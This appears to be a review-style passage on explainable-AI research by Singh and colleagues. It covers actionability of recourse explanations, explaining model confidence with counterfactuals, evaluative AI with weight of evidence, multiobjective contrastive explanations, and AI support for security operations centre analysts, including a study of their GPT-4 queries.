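Actionability is how far an explanation tells people what they can do. Researchers had often relied on their own intuition when they called their methods actionable. The University of Queensland lists two papers on actionability by Hissah Alotaibi and Singh. In *Metrics for Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2023), they tested whether two tools for assessing actionability in other fields could distinguish between two types of explanation, and concluded that both tools contained measures relevant to explainable AI. *Explain to Whom? From User Feedback to Actionable Explanations* (2025) is about using feedback from users.

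A larger team developed a questionnaire specifically for recourse, published as a preprint in 2024 and in a journal in 2025. Singh and colleagues count an explanation as actionable if people can use it to identify actions that would change the decision. They started with five instruments from other fields, including ones for patient leaflets, management research and online security advice. They drew 22 questions from these, then removed overlaps and rewrote the rest from the user's point of view, which left seven.

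They tested the questionnaire on counterfactual explanations, specific directives and prototypical explanations, which show a typical case from the data, such as a representative successful applicant. This time algorithms generated all three, and a template turned them into sentences. Half the participants saw loan decisions and imagined being the applicant. The others played a supervisor who wanted to keep an employee. One such employee, Tanya, worked overtime and was very dissatisfied with her relationships with co-workers, and a model predicted that she would resign.

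The team recruited 165 people and divided them between two studies. In the first, participants saw pairs of explanations and chose the more "actionable" one. The researchers left the word undefined so that their own idea of actionability would not influence the answers. In both settings, people chose directives significantly more often than counterfactuals, and counterfactuals more often than prototypes. In the second study, other participants rated explanations with the questionnaire. If the questionnaire worked, its ratings should follow the same order.

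They did so only in part. Directives and prototypes received significantly different ratings on all seven questions for loans and on five of the seven for employees. This was a fairly easy test, because the prototypes were not tailored to each case. Directives and counterfactuals were much harder to tell apart:

| What participants rated | Significant difference between directive and counterfactual: loans | Employees |
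|---|---|---|
| Clear and easy to understand | No | No |
| Gives the reasons for the decision | Yes | No |
| Relevant to personal circumstances | No | No |
| Socially appropriate | No | No |
| Helps to correct misunderstandings | No | No |
| Reveals at least one feasible action | No | No |
| Breaks an action into steps | Yes | Yes |

The sixth question is the closest to the team's definition of actionability, yet directives had no significant advantage on it. One participant said that the counterfactuals might not name specific actions, but that an average person would know how to improve a credit score. This weakens the original case for directives, at least for familiar problems such as credit. The clearest advantage of directives was in breaking an action into steps. However, with about 40 people in each setting, the study could have missed a small difference on the other questions.

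The two studies may also agree simply because their questions favour directives, whether or not directives are more useful. Someone asked which of two texts is more "actionable" may well choose the one that lists actions, and the seventh question is directly about steps. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they measured perceived actionability, and call for research on whether it predicts what people manage to do. They also analyse each question separately instead of combining the answers into a single score, so a high score for clarity cannot hide a low one for feasibility.

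The supervisors' ratings of personal relevance did not differ significantly, probably because the advice concerned someone else's working life. The team therefore suggests adapting the questionnaire to each domain and to the recipient's role.

### Objections to recourse advice

An explanation system can use only the information in its data. It may suggest that someone earn more when they have childcare duties, missing from the data, that prevent them from taking extra shifts. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, tested what happens when such hidden circumstances matter. Their participants played career counsellors helping rejected students reapply for an internship. The counsellors chose courses for each student to take first, aiming to get the student accepted in as few semesters as possible. The algorithm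 behind the rejection letter had no data on when each course was offered.

In the first experiment, some letters contained a counterfactual and others contained reason codes, which list the factors that counted most in the decision. Acceptance rates were similar for both. But when the timetable conflicted with the counterfactual's recommendations, students whose counsellors had followed a counterfactual were accepted later. Adding the relative weight of each factor to the reason codes did not significantly improve results. Offering two counterfactuals raised the acceptance rate, but students were still accepted later than with reason codes when the timetable conflicted. Participants who saw counterfactuals mostly focused on getting the student accepted and less on speed.

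These experiments did not test directive explanations as Singh and colleagues define them. However, the counterfactuals involved taking certain courses, which is already something a person can do, so the results probably apply to directive explanations as well. The experiments also show that relying on preferences is risky, because participants in all three liked reason codes least, even though these led to equal or better results on some measures.

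In 2021, Singh and colleagues had anticipated the problem of hidden circumstances. Their model allows each person to have different costs, and they proposed that the system learn these through dialogue. It could ask whether a second job is realistic before recommending one. Dialogue would again treat explanation as an interaction, but it requires people to disclose personal information, and the loan study included no dialogue. A planner could also offer several routes to the same goal, although some participants preferred a single clear instruction.

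Actions can also have side effects. Evan's profile included his five years of employment, so a new job might change that as well as his income. Counterfactual methods often treat features as if each could change alone. A Markov decision process can represent side effects, because each action leads to a complete new state, but someone has to specify them correctly.

The model may also change before the person reapplies. Judith, a rejected applicant in the loan study, could have learned that six months of automatic credit card payments would raise her rating to the required level. If the lender updated its model in the meantime, she might do everything it asked and be refused again. Singh and colleagues' formal definition contains a single fixed model, f. Its probabilities cover uncertainty about whether an action will work, but not about whether the lender will keep the same rule. None of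 the seven questions in the assessment tool covers whether the promised outcome will still hold.

The participants who called Evan's advice condescending were objecting to paternalism. In response, Singh and colleagues proposed the idea of "semi-protected" features, which a person may be able to change but does not want to be told to change. They compare these to body weight, which doctors are advised to discuss in careful language. For such features, a system could phrase its advice more gently or give only the counterfactual. In the later questionnaire study, participants did not rate directives as significantly less socially appropriate than counterfactuals, which suggests that whether a directive offends people depends on the particular advice.

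Recourse also assumes that the person should change and the decision rule should stay the same. An applicant may instead want to appeal because the rule is unfair or the data are wrong. The assessment tool partly covers this with its question about correcting misunderstandings. Upadhyay and colleagues treat challenges to the rule itself as a separate subject, which researchers call algorithmic contestation.

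Other researchers have since used language models to supply the missing advice. *Show Me How* (2025) describes AI agents that expand counterfactuals for people without technical training, and gives guidelines for keeping the advice relevant and guarding against invented information. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026) offers a tool for linking the information in an explanation to the actions people take in response. It responds partly to studies in which doctors and teachers could not act on the explanations they received at work.

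## Helping experts decide, 2023 to 2026

The applicants in the recourse studies received a model's decisions about them. From 2023, Singh also worked on support for people who make the decisions themselves, such as a security analyst judging whether an alert points to a real attack. An explanation should show them when to trust the AI. People over-rely on an AI if they follow it when it is wrong, and under-rely on it if they reject it when it is right.

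### Explaining why a model is unsure

Many systems display a confidence score, which is the model's estimate of how likely its prediction is to be correct. A person may reasonably ask where this score comes from. In *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2023) explained it with counterfactuals, which the loan studies had used to explain decisions. Their counterfactuals change only the confidence and leave the prediction as it is.

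They defined confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely answers. In one example, a model predicts with 57.8% confidence that a 63-year-old service worker earns less than $50,000. If the same person were a manager, the prediction would stay the same but the confidence would drop to 30.1%, so the person's occupation partly explains the higher confidence.

To generate such an explanation, the user picks a threshold T, such as 45%. The method then searches for altered data x′ that make this sum as small as possible:

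distance(x, x′) + |U(x′) − T|

Here x is the original data and U is the confidence. The new confidence must lie on the other side of T from the original, and the predicted answer must not change.

Le and colleagues presented the results as a table of examples or a graph of confidence at each value of one feature. They recruited 180 participants through Mechanical Turk. Half worked with income predictions and half with predictions about whether an employee would resign. Within each half, 30 participants received the table, 30 the graph and 30 no explanation. Each participant answered ten questions about which of three people the model would be most confident about. They earned one point for a right answer and lost two for a wrong one.

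Both formats significantly improved people's answers and their trust in the model, in both settings. The table and the graph did not differ significantly in how well people understood the model. People trusted the graph more and were more satisfied with it in the income study, but not in the employee study.

The comparison favored the explanations, because people without one saw only the three profiles and the prediction, while the others also saw how the model's confidence changed with a relevant feature. More trust is not always better, and the study did not test whether people trusted the model more when it was right than when it was wrong. Le and colleagues left the effect on decisions to later work.

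Participants' written reasons showed how explanations can mislead. In one employee question, lower pay made the model more confident that the person would resign, and the choices were daily rates of 200, 201 and 247. Instead of following this trend, one participant chose 247 because it was closest to 400, the rate in a high-confidence example they had seen. Participants found trends easier to see on the graph, but many would not extend them beyond the values it covered.

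### Evidence for several answers

An AI system usually recommends one answer, with an explanation or a confidence score, and the person accepts or rejects it. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller proposed "evaluative AI", in which the person chooses a possible answer to consider and the system shows the evidence for and against it. The person can do the same for other answers before deciding, and the system need not recommend any of them. Miller accepted that recommendations may still work best in some settings, such as when an organisation makes decisions at scale.

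Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built and tested a version of this approach, with Singh as a co-author. They measured the evidence that a feature x provides for a hypothesis h with a quantity called the weight of evidence:

woe(h | x) = log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)]

A positive value supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. The total for each hypothesis is the sum of the values for all the features.

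In this invented example, a house is old but well built, and its price could be low, medium or high. Each price range is equally likely at the start.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of houses in this range that are old | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight of evidence from age | +1.1 | −0.2 | −1.5 |
| Share of houses in this range that are well built | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Weight of evidence from construction | −1.2 | 0 | +0.8 |
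| Total | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.7 |

For the low range, the weight from age is the natural logarithm of 60% divided by 20% (the average for the other two ranges), or 1.1. A system that recommended "low" and explained only that answer would not show how close "medium" is. Adding the weights is only an approximation when there are more than two hypotheses, and applying Bayes' rule to both features together makes medium more likely than low (43% against 34%).

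Le and colleagues also let people adjust how much a feature matters. For example, a doctor looking at a photograph of a patient's skin could ignore evidence from dense hair.

In the main experiment, 302 people recruited online judged whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price, dividing 100 points between the three. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence but not the prediction, so they had to work out which price range it referred to. A third group saw no prediction but could view the evidence for all three ranges. The researchers chose the houses so that the model's prediction was wrong for half of them.

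| | Recommendation with evidence | Evidence for a hidden answer | Evidence for all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 17.8% | 41.2% | 24.4% |
| Average time (minutes) | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between how likely people thought an answer was and whether it was correct (1 or 0). Scores are better when people are confident in right answers and doubtful about wrong ones. People who saw evidence for all the answers scored slightly but significantly better than both other groups, and took no longer.

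Hiding the prediction was enough to reduce agreement with wrong answers, because people cannot copy an answer they do not see. Showing evidence for every answer also led people to reject far fewer correct predictions than showing evidence for only one unnamed answer.

Whether showing evidence for every answer is better than giving a recommendation depends partly on how often the model is right. In the experiment, showing evidence for every answer reduced agreement with wrong predictions by 20.6 percentage points but increased disagreement with right ones by 6.6 points. If those rates stayed the same, a recommendation would cause fewer reliance errors overall once the model was right more than about 76% of the time. The experiment's model was right only half the time, which favoured showing evidence for every answer.

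Another 95 people did the same task and explained their choices. Those who saw evidence for all the answers used it more often than the other groups did, and some noticed when two price ranges were almost equally well supported. But withholding a recommendation did not protect this group from misleading evidence. For one house with a high true price, the evidence pointed strongly to a medium price, and everyone in the group chose medium.

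### Conflicting results on over-reliance

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit from the approach. In the experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated how likely it was that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, using 20 facts about each individual. The model was right in 15 of the study's 20 cases. People who could call up evidence for and against had an average Brier score (lower is better) of 0.230, compared with 0.200 for people with no help and 0.173 for those who received only a recommendation, but the differences between the groups were not significant. People who could call up evidence also took about ten seconds longer per case than people with no help, and only 63% of them opened evidence in every round.

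Differences between the two experiments could explain the conflict. Kornowicz's participants chose between two answers, so evidence against one was evidence for the other, and there was less to gain from comparing them. They also had to ask for the evidence. Each person made only four estimates, and Kornowicz planned the sample to detect a medium-sized effect, so the study could have missed an improvement as small as the one in the house study. Kornowicz did not measure over-reliance directly, so people may still have copied fewer of the model's mistakes. However, participants in all the groups with AI help mentioned fewer facts about the individuals when explaining their decisions. They may have left some of the thinking to the AI even when it made no recommendation.

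Earlier research is also divided. Le and colleagues noted that explanations generally make people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether or not it is correct. In a 2021 experiment that Kornowicz reviews, making people wait for a recommendation or ask for it reduced over-reliance but did not improve their decisions compared with ordinary explanations. In a 2022 experiment, people made better decisions and learned more when they received an explanation without a recommendation.

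Explanations can also affect how well people later decide without the AI. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues tested explanations that contrast the AI's choice with the one a person would probably have made (*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, 2025). In an experiment with 628 people, these improved participants' independent decisions more than explanations that covered only the AI's choice, without reducing accuracy while participants had the AI's help. This result supports explaining recommendations better rather than removing them.

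### Comparing plans with several aims

The University of Queensland lists a 2025 article by Michelle Blom, Singh and five co-authors, *Improving tactical decision-making through multiobjective contrastive explanations*. A contrastive explanation gives the reason for choosing one option over another. This is harder when the choice is multiobjective, meaning that it involves more than one aim, such as speed and safety. An explanation can compare two plans on each aim and show what a person would gain and lose by switching.

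Suppose a commander has to send supplies by one of three routes, and a planner recommends route A:

| Route | Travel time | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 minutes | 10% |
| B | 25 minutes | 30% |
| C | 45 minutes | 15% |

If the commander asks why not C, the answer is simply that C is slower and riskier. Explaining why not B involves a trade-off, because A takes 15 minutes longer but lowers the chance of detection by 20 percentage points. A is the better choice only if avoiding each percentage point of risk is worth more than 45 seconds of delay. A commander whose troops will run out of ammunition in half an hour has good reason to choose B.

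A single overall score for each route would hide this trade-off. The comparison lets the commander reject the planner's priorities without doubting its calculations. It helps less if the estimates are wrong, since the commander may be unable to check whether the risk on route B is really 30%.

### Alert fatigue and the division of labour

A security operations centre (SOC) is a team that monitors an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. Automated tools send its analysts alerts, many of which are false alarms. When there are too many alerts to examine each one properly, analysts develop alert fatigue and may miss a real attack. According to CSIRO, analysts often ignore much of what these tools show them.

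In 2024, Mohan Baruwal Chhetri, Singh and four colleagues proposed a way to divide this work in *Towards Human-AI Teaming to Mitigate Alert Fatigue in Security Operations Centres*. Their framework, called A²C, has three modes:

- **Automation:** the AI handles routine alerts, such as a scan by the organisation's own testing software.
- **Augmentation:** the AI helps an expert decide faster, for example by collecting the recent activity of an account that has logged in from an unexpected country.
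- **Collaboration:** the analyst and the AI investigate a complex or new threat together.

The team can move between modes as a case develops. For instance, if a login that looked routine turns out to be part of an unfamiliar attack, a case the AI was handling alone can become a joint investigation.

The 2024 article sets out a vision. Four members of the CSIRO team tested the framework on benchmark datasets, in simulations with language models and in cybersecurity studies. In a 2025 paper that Singh did not co-author, they reported that it performed better than both conventional automation and selective human intervention.

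The framework depends on sending each alert to the right mode. If the AI is confident but wrong, it may close a real attack as routine before any analyst sees it. The confidence problem is more serious here than in the 2023 study, because analysts cannot question the score of an alert they never see.

### What analysts ask a language model

In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) studied what analysts do when they can choose how to use an AI. The paper appeared in IEEE conference proceedings in 2026, but its data run from 18 May 2023 to 7 March 2024. In that period, 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent 3,090 usable queries to GPT-4, an OpenAI large language model (LLM). The analysts worked at security operations centres in Ireland and Canada, and 24 of them were first-level analysts who sort incoming alerts.

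The analysts had volunteered and could use GPT-4 for any work task. They typed or pasted their queries into a web page, because the model had no access to the internet or to the company's security systems. Company policy prohibited them from entering confidential data.

Three researchers coded each query by its wording, subject and task. The most common tasks were:

| Task | Share of queries |
|---|---|
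| Understanding, analysing or writing commands | 31% |
| Writing and editing text | 22% |
| Working with code, scripts and search patterns | 11% |

Users typically asked GPT-4 what a command found on a computer did. Some asked it to improve the wording of an incident report. The researchers could match 93% of the queries to tasks, knowledge or skills in NICE, a US framework that describes cybersecurity jobs. Exchanges were short, as 41% of the queries stood alone and three-quarters of the 532 longer conversations had only two or three.

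About 4% of the queries asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Among the 950 queries about commands, 3% did, all from seven analysts. Singh and colleagues concluded that most analysts wanted evidence and context so that they could decide for themselves. They recommended that security tools show evidence first and leave out verdicts by default, but adapt to analysts who prefer direct recommendations.

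The 4% figure is weaker evidence for that preference than it seems. GPT-4 had no access to the alert or the rest of the network, so analysts had little reason to ask it for a verdict. They could also get one without asking, because GPT-4 often pointed out suspicious behaviour and suggested what to do next when they asked what a command did. The researchers coded the questions but not the answers, so it is unclear from the study how often analysts adopted the model's judgement. An analyst who accepts a wrong explanation of a command is over-relying on the AI even if they make the final decision, much like the people who followed misleading evidence in the house study.

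Over the ten months, the number of analysts using the tool rose from four in May 2023 to 25 in February 2024, and queries rose from fewer than 10 a day to more than 30. But 34 of the 45 analysts were light users, while one sent about 600 queries. Thirteen analysts stopped using the tool within one or two months. Most showed no sign of frustration, but one stopped after two wrong answers in a row and another after GPT-4 refused a request.

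Singh and colleagues had no data on speed or accuracy, and they acknowledge that novelty may have encouraged some of the use. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, cautions that the study's adoption figures do not directly measure the quality of investigations. The preference for help over verdicts fits other research. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) reports that security practitioners consistently see AI as support for their work, not as an autonomous replacement. That finding is about attitudes, though, and people who see an AI as an assistant can still trust it too much.

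The tools have also changed since 2024. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a 14-month study in which researchers worked inside a university's SOC, built an AI agent around the analysts' routine and observed its use on live cases. An agent that takes part in the investigation may be better placed to offer a verdict than a chatbot that receives pasted fragments, so analysts may ask for verdicts more often. CSIRO plans to follow the eSentire study with two years of data on GPT-4 use and to compare the logs with analysts' accounts of their experience.
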